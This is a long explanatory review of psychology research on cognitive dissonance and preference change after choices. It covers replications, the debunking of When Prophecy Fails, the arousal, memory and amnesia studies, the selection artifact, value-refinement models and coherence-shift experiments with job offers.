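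They also argued that if students had blamed the pandemic for their discomfort, the difference from the neutral essay should have disappeared too. This reply works only if dissonance caused that difference, because if the students had persuaded themselves with their own arguments, the difference would have remained even if they blamed the pandemic.

### What moved the people who argued for higher fees?

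In *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers told the Association for Psychological Science that the remaining difference "tends to support the core hypothesis" of the theory. Festinger's original version was about inconsistency, and later researchers added the requirement of free choice. Both groups that argued for higher fees were inconsistent, and both felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the neutral group.

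However, the discomfort does not seem to have driven the change. Among high-choice students who argued for higher fees, those who felt more uncomfortable or conflicted ended up less favourable to the policy. When Vaidis and colleagues adjusted for discomfort, the gap between this group and the neutral group grew from 0.46 to 0.51 points, and when they adjusted for conflict, it grew to 0.63. If discomfort had produced the change, the gap should have shrunk. This is not decisive, because the most committed opponents may have found the essay most unpleasant and also been hardest to persuade. Students also reported their feelings after giving their final opinion, when changing it might already have eased some of the discomfort.

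Bem's self-perception theory also has difficulty explaining why choice had no effect. A student who wrote because the experimenter told her to has learned little about her own opinions, so she should have shifted less than one who agreed freely. The reported discomfort is weaker evidence against the theory. Vaidis and colleagues argue that it contradicts the theory, since people need no discomfort to infer their attitudes from their behaviour, but a student could feel uncomfortable and still change her mind for another reason.

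Self-persuasion fits the results more easily. A student who spends five minutes looking for reasons to raise fees may find one she had not considered, such as better teaching, and that reason will persuade her as much whether or not she was free to refuse. Festinger and Carlsmith cite earlier experiments by Janis and King, who found that people moved further towards a position when they improvised a speech for it than when they heard one or read one out. In the Stanford recordings, students paid 1 dollar argued no better than those paid 20, but this does not rule out an effect of arguing itself.

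The replication cannot show whether people changed their views because they had acted inconsistently or because they had thought up reasons for higher fees, since those who wrote the neutral essay did neither. Experimenters could separate the two explanations by asking people with no opinion on a policy to argue for it. These people would have no view to contradict, so if they moved as much as opponents do, their own arguments would be the likely cause.

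### Conscripts, fraternities and a flood that never came

*Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* (2025), a commentary on the replication, reviews studies of military conscription and of hazing, the humiliating or painful initiations that some American student fraternities impose. Both demand far more of people than writing a five-minute essay in a laboratory. The commentary concludes that neither forced nor effortful participation produces the expected justification, and that hazing does not predict greater solidarity within a fraternity.

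The conscription studies bear less on the classic theory than this suggests. A conscript can tell himself that he had no choice, so the theory, which requires free choice, predicts no change in his attitudes. His case also fits self-persuasion quite well, because nobody asks him to think up arguments for the army, as the low-choice students, whose attitudes did shift, were asked to do for their position.

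Hazing is a better test, because students usually join a fraternity voluntarily. In a 1959 experiment, Aronson and Mills found that a harder initiation made students like a discussion group more, and textbooks often apply the result to soldiers and clubs. In *Going to College and Unpacking Hazing*, Keating, Pomerantz and colleagues likewise proposed that initiations encourage attitudes useful to the group and make its members more dependent on it. They surveyed 269 undergraduates in single-sex organizations about their experiences. A survey of members misses people who left because of hazing, so studies that follow students over time, such as those in the commentary, are more informative.

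The most famous evidence from outside the laboratory is *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The three psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe. According to the book, the group had done little to attract converts before the date. When no flood came, the group announced that the light it had spread had saved the world, and began recruiting eagerly.

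Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared this account with the researchers' notes, some of them newly unsealed, and concluded that it is largely false. Martin had reported messages from aliens as early as April 1954 telling her to spread the news. Charles Laughead, one of her main followers, had published her prophecy in a magazine and announced a book of her teachings. Festinger could have counted some of Kelly's other examples as responses to disappointment, because they date from 18 and 19 December, after the aliens had missed a first appointment, but he could not have explained the evidence from the spring and summer this way.

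The notes also show that Riecken took an active part in events. The group revered him as "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to arrive, he pressed members to admit that the prophecy had failed, walked out, and asked Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead answered that he had given up almost everything and could not let himself doubt. This sounds like dissonance reduction, but Laughead was also comforting someone he thought spiritually important. Martin did not produce the message about the world being saved until Riecken had come back and declared that his doubts were gone. Kelly reports that Martin later recanted and that the group soon dissolved.

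Studies of other groups also give the book little support. Kelly cites research on Pentecostals who showed no burst of recruiting after a failed apocalypse, and on a Baha'i group that lost members and enthusiasm. He adds that reviews of failed prophecies tend to overcount surviving groups, because they are easier to find than groups that have collapsed.

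## Does the change come from discomfort, self-observation or memory?

Suppose a woman picks Greece over Thailand and an hour later likes Greece more than she did before. According to the dissonance account, giving up Thailand made her uncomfortable, and she changed her preferences to feel better. According to the self-perception account, she noticed that she had picked Greece and concluded that she must like it, which doesn't require her to feel anything. In both accounts, the change comes after the choice and seems to require her to remember choosing.

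### Blaming a pill

People sometimes misjudge what is making them tense or excited. JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos, cites a study in which some men met a female experimenter after crossing a frightening suspension bridge. They were more likely than the other men to phone her later, apparently because they had mistaken their fear for attraction.

If dissonance is a form of arousal, people should be able to misjudge its source. Zanna and Cooper (1974) tested this in *Dissonance and the pill* with 77 male first-year students, who took a placebo pill that was supposedly part of a separate experiment. Some students expected the pill to make them tense, some expected it to relax them, and the rest expected no side effects. The students then wrote essays against their own views, either with a clear chance to refuse or with little choice.

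Among students who expected no side effects from the pill, those who freely chose to write the essay moved further towards its position than those who had little choice. This difference almost disappeared among students who expected the pill to make them tense, and it grew among those who expected it to relax them. Zanna and Cooper argue that students who blame the pill for their unease have no reason to change their opinions, while students who feel uneasy despite a supposedly calming pill conclude that the essay must really be bothering them.

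The pill study is the best-known evidence for discomfort, because self-perception theory gives no obvious reason why the pills should matter. But its 77 students were split into six groups of only about 13, and two groups of that size have to differ by about 0.8 standard deviations to reach significance. The multilab replication also failed to find the effect that the pill removed, a larger shift in people who wrote by choice. The replication did not use pills, so it did not test whether they make a difference.

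Critics also objected that people associate pills with bad experiences, which might lead them to interpret any arousal as unpleasant. So Losch and Cacioppo (1990), in *Cognitive dissonance may enhance sympathetic tonus*, gave people something other than a pill to blame for their arousal. They concluded that people change their attitudes to get rid of a negative feeling, and that arousal alone is not enough.

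### Signs of discomfort in the body and brain

Croyle and Cooper's first experiment was the model for the multilab replication. Their second, reported in *Dissonance arousal*, recorded skin conductance, a sign of arousal, in 30 men. Those who freely wrote against their own views showed more spontaneous changes in skin conductance than the others, but they did not change their attitudes. They may have blamed the recording equipment for how they felt, as Zanna and Cooper's students blamed the pill. Even if so, neither experiment shows arousal and attitude change together, because the first found attitude change but did not measure arousal.

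In a brain-imaging experiment by van Veen and colleagues, people lying in an uncomfortable scanner answered questions as if they were enjoying it, supposedly to reassure a nervous patient who could see their answers (described in Cho, 2024, *A Review of Studies on the Neurocognitive Mechanism of Choice-Induced Judgment Change*). A control group did the same for money. The unpaid group's attitudes to the scanner improved more. Within the unpaid group, attitudes improved most in people who, while giving the false answers, had more activity in the anterior insula, which often responds to unpleasant feelings, and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which responds to conflict. This fits the dissonance account, but it is a correlation, and neither region responds only to discomfort.

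Two other experiments interfered with brain activity after people had chosen and just before they rated the items again. Mengarelli and colleagues used a weak electric current to reduce activity in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and preferences no longer changed. They still changed when the current was applied to the right side or only simulated. Izuma and colleagues reduced the change with magnetic pulses to the posterior medial frontal cortex, but not with pulses to a region further back. Extra noise in the second ratings would not by itself lower average spread, so these results are hard to attribute to the selection artifact.

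At least part of the change therefore seems to depend on something that happens after the choice, though not necessarily relief from discomfort. Izuma and colleagues could not tell whether the brain region they disrupted detects an inconsistency or resolves it, and the stimulation might also have made it harder for people to recall what they had chosen.

Eddie Harmon-Jones and colleagues propose that inconsistency is unpleasant because conflicting plans make it hard to act. In one of their experiments, people changed their preferences after a choice if they were sitting up but not if they were lying down, a position that presumably made them less ready to act. However, several brain-scanner studies have found preference change in people who were lying down.

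### Reading one's own behaviour

The psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people partly learn their own attitudes as an outsider would, from their behavior and its circumstances. They rely on this most when their feelings are weak or unclear. An observer who hears a man praise a dull task for 1 dollar will probably think he enjoyed it, but if the man received 20 dollars, the money explains the praise. According to Bem, the man draws the same conclusion about himself.

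*Attitude change and attitude attribution* reports an experiment in which observers each watched another student do a dull task and then describe it insincerely. The observers then guessed how much that student had enjoyed the task. In some conditions, the students who did the task liked it more after a small reward, and in others they liked it more after a large one. The observers' guesses closely followed both patterns, so someone with no access to the students' feelings could work out how their attitudes would change.

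This does not show that the students worked it out as the observers did. The observers also guessed that students enjoyed the task least when they had freely chosen to describe it falsely, the opposite of what self-perception theory predicts.

Russell Fazio, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper proposed in 1977 that self-perception and dissonance explain different cases. In their view, people infer their attitude from their behaviour when they argue for a position they find acceptable, though it isn't quite their own. When they argue for a position they reject, they feel dissonance and change their attitude to reduce it. In their experiment, some students could blame any unease on the small booth they were sitting in. Having this explanation removed the attitude change among students who had argued for a position they rejected, but not among those who had argued for one they found acceptable.

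This division is harder to apply to choices between products or holidays. A person choosing between two destinations she likes equally finds both acceptable and has no strong feeling about which is better, so self-perception should apply. But she also gives up something attractive, which Brehm thought caused dissonance. Both accounts therefore predict the most change after close choices, so researchers cannot use the size of the gap between the first ratings to tell them apart.

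Varying what people think they are choosing for is a better way to tell these explanations apart. Cho describes four experiments by Nakamura and Kawabata in which people chose between faces shown for 10 milliseconds, too briefly to see consciously. People who tried to pick the face they preferred later liked the chosen face more. People who tried to pick the rounder face did not. This fits the self-perception account, because picking a round face tells people nothing about what they like. The account also predicts that people who tried to pick the less attractive face would later like it less, but their liking did not change.

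In the last experiment, people learned after choosing that their selections had been random, and they still came to like the chosen faces more. This is close to testing a choice that people know is arbitrary, except that they thought they were really choosing at the time. If they had inferred their liking from the choice when they rated the faces again, they should have discounted the choice. Cho suggests that their liking had already changed during the choice and that the later explanation did not reverse it. They may also have ignored or disbelieved the explanation.

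### Patients who forgot what they chose

Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001), in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, pointed out that both accounts seem to rely on memory, because a person who has forgotten a choice cannot trace her discomfort to it or infer anything from it. They therefore tested 12 patients with amnesia, who have great difficulty forming new memories, and 12 people of similar age.

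Everyone ranked 15 art prints. After three minutes of naming American cities, they chose which of two pairs of prints they would rather hang at home. One pair was the prints they had ranked 4th and 10th, and the other was their 6th and 12th. They then named foreign cities, ranked the prints again and took a memory test. When people in the comparison group correctly recognised a print from one of the pairs, they were right 91 per cent of the time about whether they had chosen it. The patients were right 44 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

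Yet average spread was 2.33 places among the patients and 1.98 in the comparison group. In a second experiment, 32 Harvard students followed the same steps, but half of them counted tones while choosing and re-ranking. Counting reduced the share of critical prints they could later identify from 67 to 35 per cent, but spread was almost the same in the two groups (1.35 and 1.32). Lieberman and colleagues concluded that the change is fairly automatic and needs little conscious thought or memory.

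Neither experiment had a rate-rate-choose control. Lieberman and colleagues did have people rank a second set of prints twice without choosing between them, and found almost no spread. But this cannot detect the selection artifact, which arises only when a choice sorts the items. In the first experiment, about 36 per cent of people chose the pair they had ranked lower on average, and such choices reveal a lot about errors in the first ranking.

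Lieberman and colleagues acknowledge that the patients' preferences, if they changed at all, might have changed within seconds, while the choice was still in mind.

### Remembered and forgotten choices

In *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory* (2017), Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues repeated the test with the missing control. Twenty healthy adults rated 120 holiday destinations from 1 to 8, chose one destination from each of 25 similarly rated pairs, rated all the destinations again, and then chose from another 25 pairs. In a surprise test at the end, they said whether they had chosen or rejected each destination.

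Chammat and colleagues counted a pair as remembered only if the participant was right about both destinations, because someone who has forgotten a choice may simply say she chose the one she likes. Guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. For remembered pairs, spread was larger when the choice came before the second rating than when it came after (p = .005), but for forgotten pairs there was no difference. During the second rating, the left hippocampus, a region important for memory, also responded more strongly if the choice had already been made than if it came later, again only for remembered pairs.

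Chammat and colleagues then tested 12 patients with mild memory impairment. The patients' ratings spread a great deal after early choices, as in the amnesia study, but for forgotten pairs they spread no more than for late choices. The amnesia result therefore looks like an artifact. The result for remembered pairs is harder to interpret, because only 26.8 per cent of the patients' memory answers were correct and guessing would give 25 per cent. When the researchers counted only answers that patients said they were sure of, they still found preference change for the remembered pairs.

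The scoring is also a problem. The memory test came soon after the late choices but long after the early ones, so people probably remembered the late ones better. When they had forgotten a choice and answered with the item they now liked more, they would have been right mainly about pairs whose ratings had moved apart.

For example, suppose preferences are fixed, and noise gives half the pairs a spread of 2 points and the other half 0. A woman truly remembers 40 per cent of her early choices and 60 per cent of her late ones, and for the rest she gets right only the pairs that spread apart. The pairs scored as remembered then have these average spreads:

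early choices = (0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2) / 0.7 = 1.43

late choices = (0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) / 0.8 = 1.25

Forgotten pairs average 0 for both early and late choices, so preferences seem to change only when people remember their choices, although no preference has changed. If researchers count all pairs together, early and late choices both average 1, so no change appears. Chammat and colleagues also found no preference change in their healthy adults when they counted pairs this way. The rate-rate-choose control doesn't rule out an artifact once researchers sort the pairs by memory, though this doesn't show that Chammat and colleagues' result is one.

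Experiments that change what people remember avoid this problem. Cho reports that Salti and colleagues reminded some people of their choices during the second rating, and that only those people showed a significant change overall. Izuma and colleagues also used reminders, which may explain why they found a change. But reminders make it easy for people to give ratings that merely look consistent.

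The same laboratory later tested whether people change their ratings to see themselves as consistent. After the first choices, Hagège and colleagues showed people messages that encouraged a sense of being consistent, undermined it, or had nothing to do with it. Preferences for remembered items changed in the groups whose messages encouraged this sense or were unrelated to it, but not in the group whose messages undermined it.

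Cho points out that three of the studies linking preference change to memory came from one laboratory, with overlapping teams and nearly identical procedures. A later, independent study by Voigt and colleagues, in which people bid for snacks, also found a change only for choices that people clearly remembered. An earlier odour study by Coppin and colleagues found a change whether or not people remembered their choices, but it lacked the control.

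| Study | Rate-rate-choose control | Change depended on memory |
|---|---|---|
| Lieberman and colleagues, art prints | No | No |
| Coppin and colleagues (2010), odours | No | No |
| Salti and colleagues (2014), holidays | Yes | Yes |
| Chammat and colleagues, holidays | Yes | Yes |
| Hagège and colleagues (2018), holidays | Yes | Yes |
| Voigt and colleagues (2019), snacks | Yes | Yes |

The studies with the control all point the same way, so memory probably matters, but it may not be enough. *Shaping Preferences Through Memory* reports on 33 people aged 20 to 75. The younger participants' preferences changed, but the older participants' did not, even for choices they remembered. However, Chammat and colleagues did find a change for remembered choices in healthy adults over 50, and the sample of 33 is too small to settle the matter.

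Memory and preference change could also have a common cause, such as how much attention a person pays. In *A common mechanism underlying choice's influence on preference and memory*, DuBrow, Eberts and Murty (2019) had 54 people uncover pictures by selecting one of two Japanese characters, sometimes freely and sometimes on instruction. People liked a character more the more often they freely selected it, and less the more often they were told to select it. The study had no rate-rate-choose control, so existing preferences could explain the rise. They cannot explain the fall, because the instructions did not depend on what people liked.

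The more closely a person's liking followed their free choices, the more choosing improved their memory for the pictures a day later. But the characters that gained most in liking were not the ones whose pictures people remembered best. Choosing may therefore affect memory and liking separately.

Chammat and colleagues reject the idea that discomfort sets in straight after a choice. They think nothing changes until a person has to rate or choose again, recalls what she did before and adjusts her answer to stay consistent. Bem's self-perception theory puts the change at a similar point, but in his account the person is trying to find out what she likes.

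### Judgments that involve no liking

If people adjust their ratings to match their choices, they might do so even when the ratings have nothing to do with liking. Cho calls this choice-induced judgment change and reports two experiments from her own group. In the first, people rated how heavily a computer had blended each of a series of face photographs, chose the more blended of two they had rated similarly, and rated the photographs again. They rated the chosen photographs as more blended than before and the rejected ones as less blended. Because people automatically like or dislike faces, Cho then switched to clusters of randomly placed dots. People judged how round the clusters looked, and the result was the same.

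Cho reports no comparison with choices made after the second rating, so the selection artifact may explain all of these results. Noisy ratings of roundness can produce this artifact as easily as noisy ratings of liking.

If the effect still appears with a proper control, regret over a lost option cannot fully explain it, because nobody loses anything by calling one cluster of dots rounder than another. Explanations based on reward would also be incomplete. Festinger's general definition of dissonance would still apply, since it covers any pair of inconsistent thoughts. Self-perception would also still apply, as would Cho's view that people want their successive judgments to agree.

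### A chooser with a record and no feelings

The accounts make different predictions about a chooser that has no feelings but can look up its past choices. The table shows how its later ratings should change under each account, assuming the chooser works as that account describes.

| Account | Accurate record | Record with the choice reversed | Record that marks the choice as random | Record deleted before the second rating |
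|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt discomfort | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Self-perception | Towards what it chose, mostly where its own estimates are uncertain | Towards what it rejected | No change | No change |
| Consistency with remembered choices | Towards what it chose | Towards what it rejected | Towards what it chose, if it still counts the choice as its own | No change |
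| Automatic change at the time of choice | Towards what it chose | Towards what it chose | Towards what it chose | Towards what it chose |

Another possible version of dissonance theory involves no feelings. The chooser detects an inconsistency and revises whatever is easiest to revise. This version's predictions would match those in the third row. The pill experiment is evidence against it for people, because an inconsistency between an essay and an opinion would remain whatever the pill was supposed to do.

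Inferring a preference from a record of a past choice is reasonable only if the choice reflected something that the chooser's current estimates leave out, such as reasons the chooser has since forgotten. Suppose someone estimates the value of Greece at 6.1 and Thailand at 6.0, and picks Greece for that reason alone. If they later look up the choice and raise Greece to 6.3 because of it, they have counted the same small difference twice.

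## How much of the change happens before the choice is made?

Suppose a woman has rated Greece and Thailand about equally and is choosing between them. While deciding, she remembers how much she dislikes humid weather. She picks Greece, and later she rates Thailand lower than she did at first. She rejected Thailand because she had already come to like it less, so the rejection didn't cause the lower rating.

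According to the value refinement account, deliberating over a hard choice changes people's estimates of the options' values before they choose. The rate-rate-choose control does not rule out this change, or any other effect of comparing the options, so value refinement may account for some of the pooled effect of 0.40.

In *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, Lee and Daunizeau (2020) argued that refinement could explain the main features of spread without any discomfort or self-observation after the choice. They also thought it made better evolutionary sense, because reconsidering two close options helps a person choose well, while overrating whatever one happened to pick looks harmful.

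### How thinking could spread the values apart

On this account, a person starts with a quick, rough estimate of what each option is worth to her. If the estimates are close together or very uncertain, the choice is hard and she thinks more, which changes the estimates. She chooses once she is confident enough that one option is better.

Lee and Daunizeau (2021), in *Trading mental effort for confidence in the metacognitive control of value-based decision-making*, turned this into equations. Each option has an estimated value m and a variance v, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. If both estimates are equally uncertain and the gap between them is D, her confidence that the leading option really is the better one is

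confidence = Φ(D / √(2v))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An amount of thinking z then does two things:

new v = 1 / (1/v + βz)

new m = m + a random shift with average 0 and variance γz

The first equation makes each estimate more precise, and the second moves it up or down. The shift is random from her point of view, because she can't know what she will think of until she has thought of it. The constants β and γ set how much a unit of thinking achieves. In this version, she decides how much to think by finding the z that maximizes

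R × expected confidence − αz

where R is the importance of the decision and α is the cost of a unit of effort. The model then gives her expected spread:

expected spread = 2√(γz/π) × exp(−D² / (4γz))

For example, suppose v is 1 for every option and she does one unit of thinking with β = 1 and γ = 0.5.

| | Hard choice (estimates of 6.2 and 6.0) | Easy choice (estimates of 8.0 and 6.0) |
|---|---|---|
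| Confidence before thinking | 56% | 92% |
| Average confidence after thinking | 75% | 93% |
| Chance that the other option takes the lead | 42% | 2% |
| Expected spread | 0.78 | 0.11 |

If R is 10 and α is 1, the effort of thinking this much is a loss of 1 to her. The confidence she gains is worth about 2 in the hard choice and only 0.06 in the easy one, so she will think about the hard choice and make the easy one straight away.

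Thinking about two options before choosing changes a person's estimate of each one's value, but it does not raise or lower either estimate on average. Spread is positive because she then chooses whichever option she now values more. The selection artifact arises in much the same way, except that noise changes only her ratings, not her opinion of the options.

### Certainty, confidence and effort

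In their 2020 experiment, Lee and Daunizeau had 123 people rate 108 sweet snacks and say how certain they were of each rating. The participants also chose one snack from each of a series of pairs, said how confident they were in each choice, and rated all the snacks again. Sixty-five people made their choices after the first round of ratings, and the other 58 made theirs after the second.

Spread averaged 5.0 points in the first group and 2.6 in the second, so about half of the first group's spread was an artifact. The table shows how strongly spread was related to three other measures among the people who made their choice between the ratings. A weight of 0.2 means that spread rises by 0.2 standard deviations when the measure rises by one.

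| Measure | Refinement predicts | Dissonance predicts, according to Lee and Daunizeau | Weight | Difference from the late choosers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between first ratings | Less spread | Less spread | −0.295 | −0.095 (p = .004) |
| Certainty about first ratings | Less spread | More spread | −0.065 | Not significant (p = .096) |
| Confidence in the choice | More spread | Less spread | 0.200 | 0.044 (p = .049) |

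The weights match the refinement column, but the selection artifact would produce the same pattern. Someone who is unsure how much she likes a snack probably rates it less consistently, and noise in the first ratings produces the artifact. A confident choice is also more likely to reflect a true difference in liking that the first ratings missed. The most important evidence is therefore the comparison with the late choosers, who had not yet chosen when they gave their ratings, and it gives only modest support for refinement. The relation with confidence was nearly four-fifths as large among late choosers as among early choosers, and the relation with certainty did not differ reliably between the groups.

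A defender of dissonance theory could also say that people talk themselves into a choice within seconds and then report feeling confident. Lee and Daunizeau answer that this can't explain the result for certainty, which people reported before choosing. But the control doesn't clearly support that result. They also concede that it is debatable what dissonance theory predicts about certainty.

In the experiment, quicker choices went with more spread, even after adjusting for how hard the choice was. This is harder to fit to the account, because if thinking changes the estimates, longer thinking might be expected to produce more spread. Lee and Daunizeau suggest that people demand less confidence as time passes, so they choose quickly and confidently if one option pulls ahead early, and otherwise eventually settle for a small difference. They accept that other assumptions would predict a different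 relation, so response times aren't clear evidence for or against their account.

In a 2021 experiment, Lee and Daunizeau tested the equations on 41 people choosing between foods. People took longer and reported more effort when the first ratings were close or uncertain. They also took longer over choices that decided what they would have to eat at the end, and less time when each second cost them 20 cents of their bonus, although they did not report less effort when they hurried. When Lee and Daunizeau fitted the model to response times and effort alone, it predicted each person's confidence, changes of mind and spread better than chance.

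That is good evidence that people ration their thinking roughly as the model describes. It is weaker evidence about what causes spread, because nobody in this experiment chose after both ratings. People think longest about close, uncertain pairs, and the artifact should also be largest for those pairs.

### Ratings taken at the moment of choice

Lee and Holyoak tried to observe the change while it was happening. They asked 178 people online to rate 100 snacks from 1 to 100, choose one snack from each of 50 pairs, and rate the snacks again. One group chose by clicking on the snack they preferred. Another group used two sliders to rate both snacks side by side, and the higher-rated snack counted as their choice. A third group used the sliders and then clicked.

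| Group (number of people) | Spread from first ratings to the moment of choice | Spread from first ratings to final ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a snack (60) | Not measured | 2.1 |
| Rated both, then clicked (58) | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Rated both, higher rating counted as the choice (60) | 6.5 | 2.2 |

Lee and Holyoak conclude that the values of the two snacks spread apart during deliberation, which makes the choice easier, and then move partway back. The spread that remains is fairly convincing evidence of real change, because the researchers fixed the pairs in advance using other people's ratings. They therefore did not select pairs that a participant had rated equally by mistake, so errors in the first ratings should favour the chosen snack about as often as the rejected one.

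The spread at the moment of choice is harder to interpret. Suppose a man values two snacks at exactly 50 each, but his hand slips on the sliders and he rates one 53 and the other 47. The first snack counts as his choice, so the measured spread is 6, and it disappears when he rates the snacks again. This kind of noise produces a large spread that then shrinks, even in someone whose preferences never change. It would also explain why the measured spread was larger when the sliders decided the choice.

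Lee and Holyoak compared their data with simulations and rejected noise as the whole explanation. They also acknowledge that people may have moved the sliders further apart to make their choice clear, or may have decided privately first and then set the sliders to match. The experiment is therefore better evidence that something changed than that it changed before people had made up their minds.

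### Two job offers

In the snack experiments, people rated whole options. *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak, 2004) instead examined the considerations behind a choice, so it is the closest laboratory parallel to settling a conflict between values.

They told 80 students in Los Angeles to imagine they were about to graduate and were waiting for job offers. Each student rated features that an offer might include, such as a cubicle or a short commute, from −5 (highly undesirable) to +5 (highly desirable). She also rated how much weight she would give to salary, holidays, office and commute, from 0 to 8. After an unrelated task, she received offers from two department store chains:

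| | Splendor | Bonnie's Best |
|---|---|---|
| Commute | 18 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Office | Private | Cubicle |
| Salary | $600 below the industry average of $40,000 | $800 above it |
| Holidays | Minimal | Generous |

The experimenters added one more feature, location, and assigned it at random. For half the students, Splendor was in a lively part of town and Bonnie's Best in a dull industrial one, and for the rest the locations were swapped. Location decided most of the choices, with 92 per cent of students choosing Splendor when it was in the lively area and 72 per cent choosing Bonnie's Best when it was there instead.

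When the students rated the other features again after choosing, they thought better of the features of the job they had taken and worse of those of the job they had turned down. Students who chose Splendor also came to give more weight to office and commute than those who chose Bonnie's Best, although the two groups had not differed reliably at the start. Only the weight they gave to salary did not reliably diverge. Before the offers, a student's views on commuting did little to predict her views on holidays, but afterwards both tended to favor the same job.

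Simon and colleagues call these movements coherence shifts and explain them with a network whose links run in both directions. A liking for short commutes favours Splendor, and a growing inclination towards Splendor makes a short commute seem more important and a high salary less so. Splendor's lead grows until the considerations mostly favour it. Unlike value refinement, this model has the emerging choice influence thoughts about the options, as well as the other way round.

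To find out when the shift happens, Simon and colleagues removed the location from the offers and told 80 new students that another company might buy one of the two chains and cancel its new jobs. They asked the students not to decide until they heard more. While waiting, the students rated all the features, and only then said which way they were leaning. After learning that there would be no takeover, they chose an offer and rated everything again. Simon and colleagues dropped four students who had switched sides.

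| Average rating in favour of Splendor's features (−1 to +1) | Before the offers | While waiting | After choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Splendor (36) | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Chose Bonnie's Best (40) | −0.07 | −0.22 | −0.27 |
| Difference between the groups | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The difference between the groups grew by 0.25, and nearly two-thirds of that growth came before anyone had committed to a job. This goes against Festinger's claim that change begins only with commitment. However, almost all of the early change occurred among students who chose Bonnie's Best, and the changes among the others were not significant. The weights also changed less than in the first experiment, and only those for commuting diverged reliably. Only four students switched, so many of the others may have privately decided while they were supposed to be waiting.

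Every student received the same two offers, so the selection artifact should be small here, as it was for the final spread in Lee and Holyoak's experiment. A passing mood could still look like a shift if it affected both the choice and the ratings students gave within the same few minutes.

### How long the shifts lasted

Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, repeated the task with 28 students and tested them again a week later. They told the students that both chains had moved out of state, so the offers no longer mattered. On a scale from −5 to +5, an index of how far the ratings favoured the chosen job rose from 0.41 at the start to 0.95 at the decision. A week later it was 0.10, which was not reliably different from the starting value.

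The weights recovered less clearly. The weight given to considerations against the chosen job fell from 5.70 to 4.57 at the decision and was 4.75 a week later. The weight given to considerations in its favour rose from 5.70 to 5.90, then fell to 5.16. By the end, the students gave both kinds less weight than at the start, and the gap between them had shrunk from 1.33 at the decision to 0.41. With 28 people, it isn't possible to say whether the remaining gap was real.

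In a second experiment, 82 students made two job choices and gave their last ratings within about 15 minutes. Desirability ratings returned to their starting level in three of the four groups of choosers but stayed shifted among those who had picked Bonnie's Best. The researchers wondered whether accepting a cubicle and a long commute for more money had made these students more self-conscious about their decision. This group was also the largest, with about 52 people, so a lasting shift was easier to detect.

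A change in the wording of the questions may explain part of both the rise and the fall. At the decision, students rated a cubicle "At Bonnie's Best", which might have reminded them of the good salary there. The first and last questionnaires didn't mention a company. Simon and colleagues acknowledge the difference but doubt that it could move the ratings of every feature in the predicted direction. It could still exaggerate how quickly the preferences faded, because the ratings returned to their earlier levels when the original wording returned.

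### Change that deliberation cannot explain

Refinement can't explain all of the change, because people's ratings also moved a little after blind choices, when they had nothing to deliberate about. Lee and Daunizeau use this to estimate how much of the change comes after an ordinary choice. They put the effect of a blind choice in Sharot and colleagues' experiment at 0.07 points, compared with 0.38 for ordinary choices and 0.11 for late choices in other work from the same laboratory. Subtracting the late-choice effect, which is an artifact, leaves 0.27 for ordinary choices, and the blind-choice effect is about a quarter of that.

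This suggests that up to three-quarters of the change could happen before the choice, but the figure is very rough because it combines small studies with different procedures. A blind choice may also cause less dissonance than an ordinary one, since the chooser doesn't knowingly give anything up. If so, more than a quarter of the ordinary effect would come after the choice.

The memory studies are a further difficulty for refinement, because change through refinement shouldn't depend on people remembering what they chose. Lee and Daunizeau suggest that hard choices make people think more, and that the extra thought both changes how much they value the options and makes the choice memorable. This could explain why preference change and memory go together. It less easily explains why reminding people of their choices increased the change in Salti and colleagues' experiment, unless the reminder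 also made them recall what they had been thinking.

### Discovering a preference or creating one

Even if all the change came before the choice, it could be explained in two ways. The woman who remembers that she hates humidity may have learned what she wanted all along, or she may have started to favour Greece for some slight reason, which then made humidity seem worse than it had before.

Many of the findings fit both readings. In Lee and Daunizeau's 2020 experiment, for example, people's first ratings predicted 68 per cent of their choices and their second ratings 79 per cent, a larger improvement than among the late choosers. Second ratings would fit the choice better whether people had discovered their tastes or adjusted them to the choice. The model also fits both readings, since its equations let thinking change the estimates without requiring them to move towards a true value.

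Influencing the choice with something irrelevant can help separate the readings. Simon and colleagues randomly assigned a job's location, which changed the job most students chose. The weights students gave to things like holidays and a private office then shifted to match. A student can't learn how much she values these things from a lively neighbourhood, so the result favours the second reading. The evidence would be stronger if the study had compared students by assigned location rather than by chosen job. Location may not have been entirely irrelevant either, since a private office might really be nicer in a good part of town.

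Another test is to have people decide again once the first shift has faded. In *The Elasticity of Preferences*, people repeated the same decision six to eight weeks later. By then their preferences had returned almost to their original levels, and they shifted again to support whichever option people chose the second time. If people had discovered what they really wanted by making the first decision, their new preferences should have lasted, and some people's preferences should not have shifted in the opposite direction after the second.

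People show the same tendency when they judge facts. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports experiments on a complicated legal case, in which people who changed their preferred verdict also changed their evaluation of the evidence to fit the new one, and they can't all have been correcting an earlier misreading.

The most direct test would check the ratings against later enjoyment. Researchers could have people rate snacks, choose between them, rate them again, and then eat them on several later days. If deliberation reveals tastes, the second ratings should predict enjoyment better than the first, and the improvement should be larger than in people who rate the snacks twice without choosing. If deliberation only justifies the option people are about to choose, the second ratings should predict the choice better but not the enjoyment. The snack and job-offer experiments did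 not include such a test.

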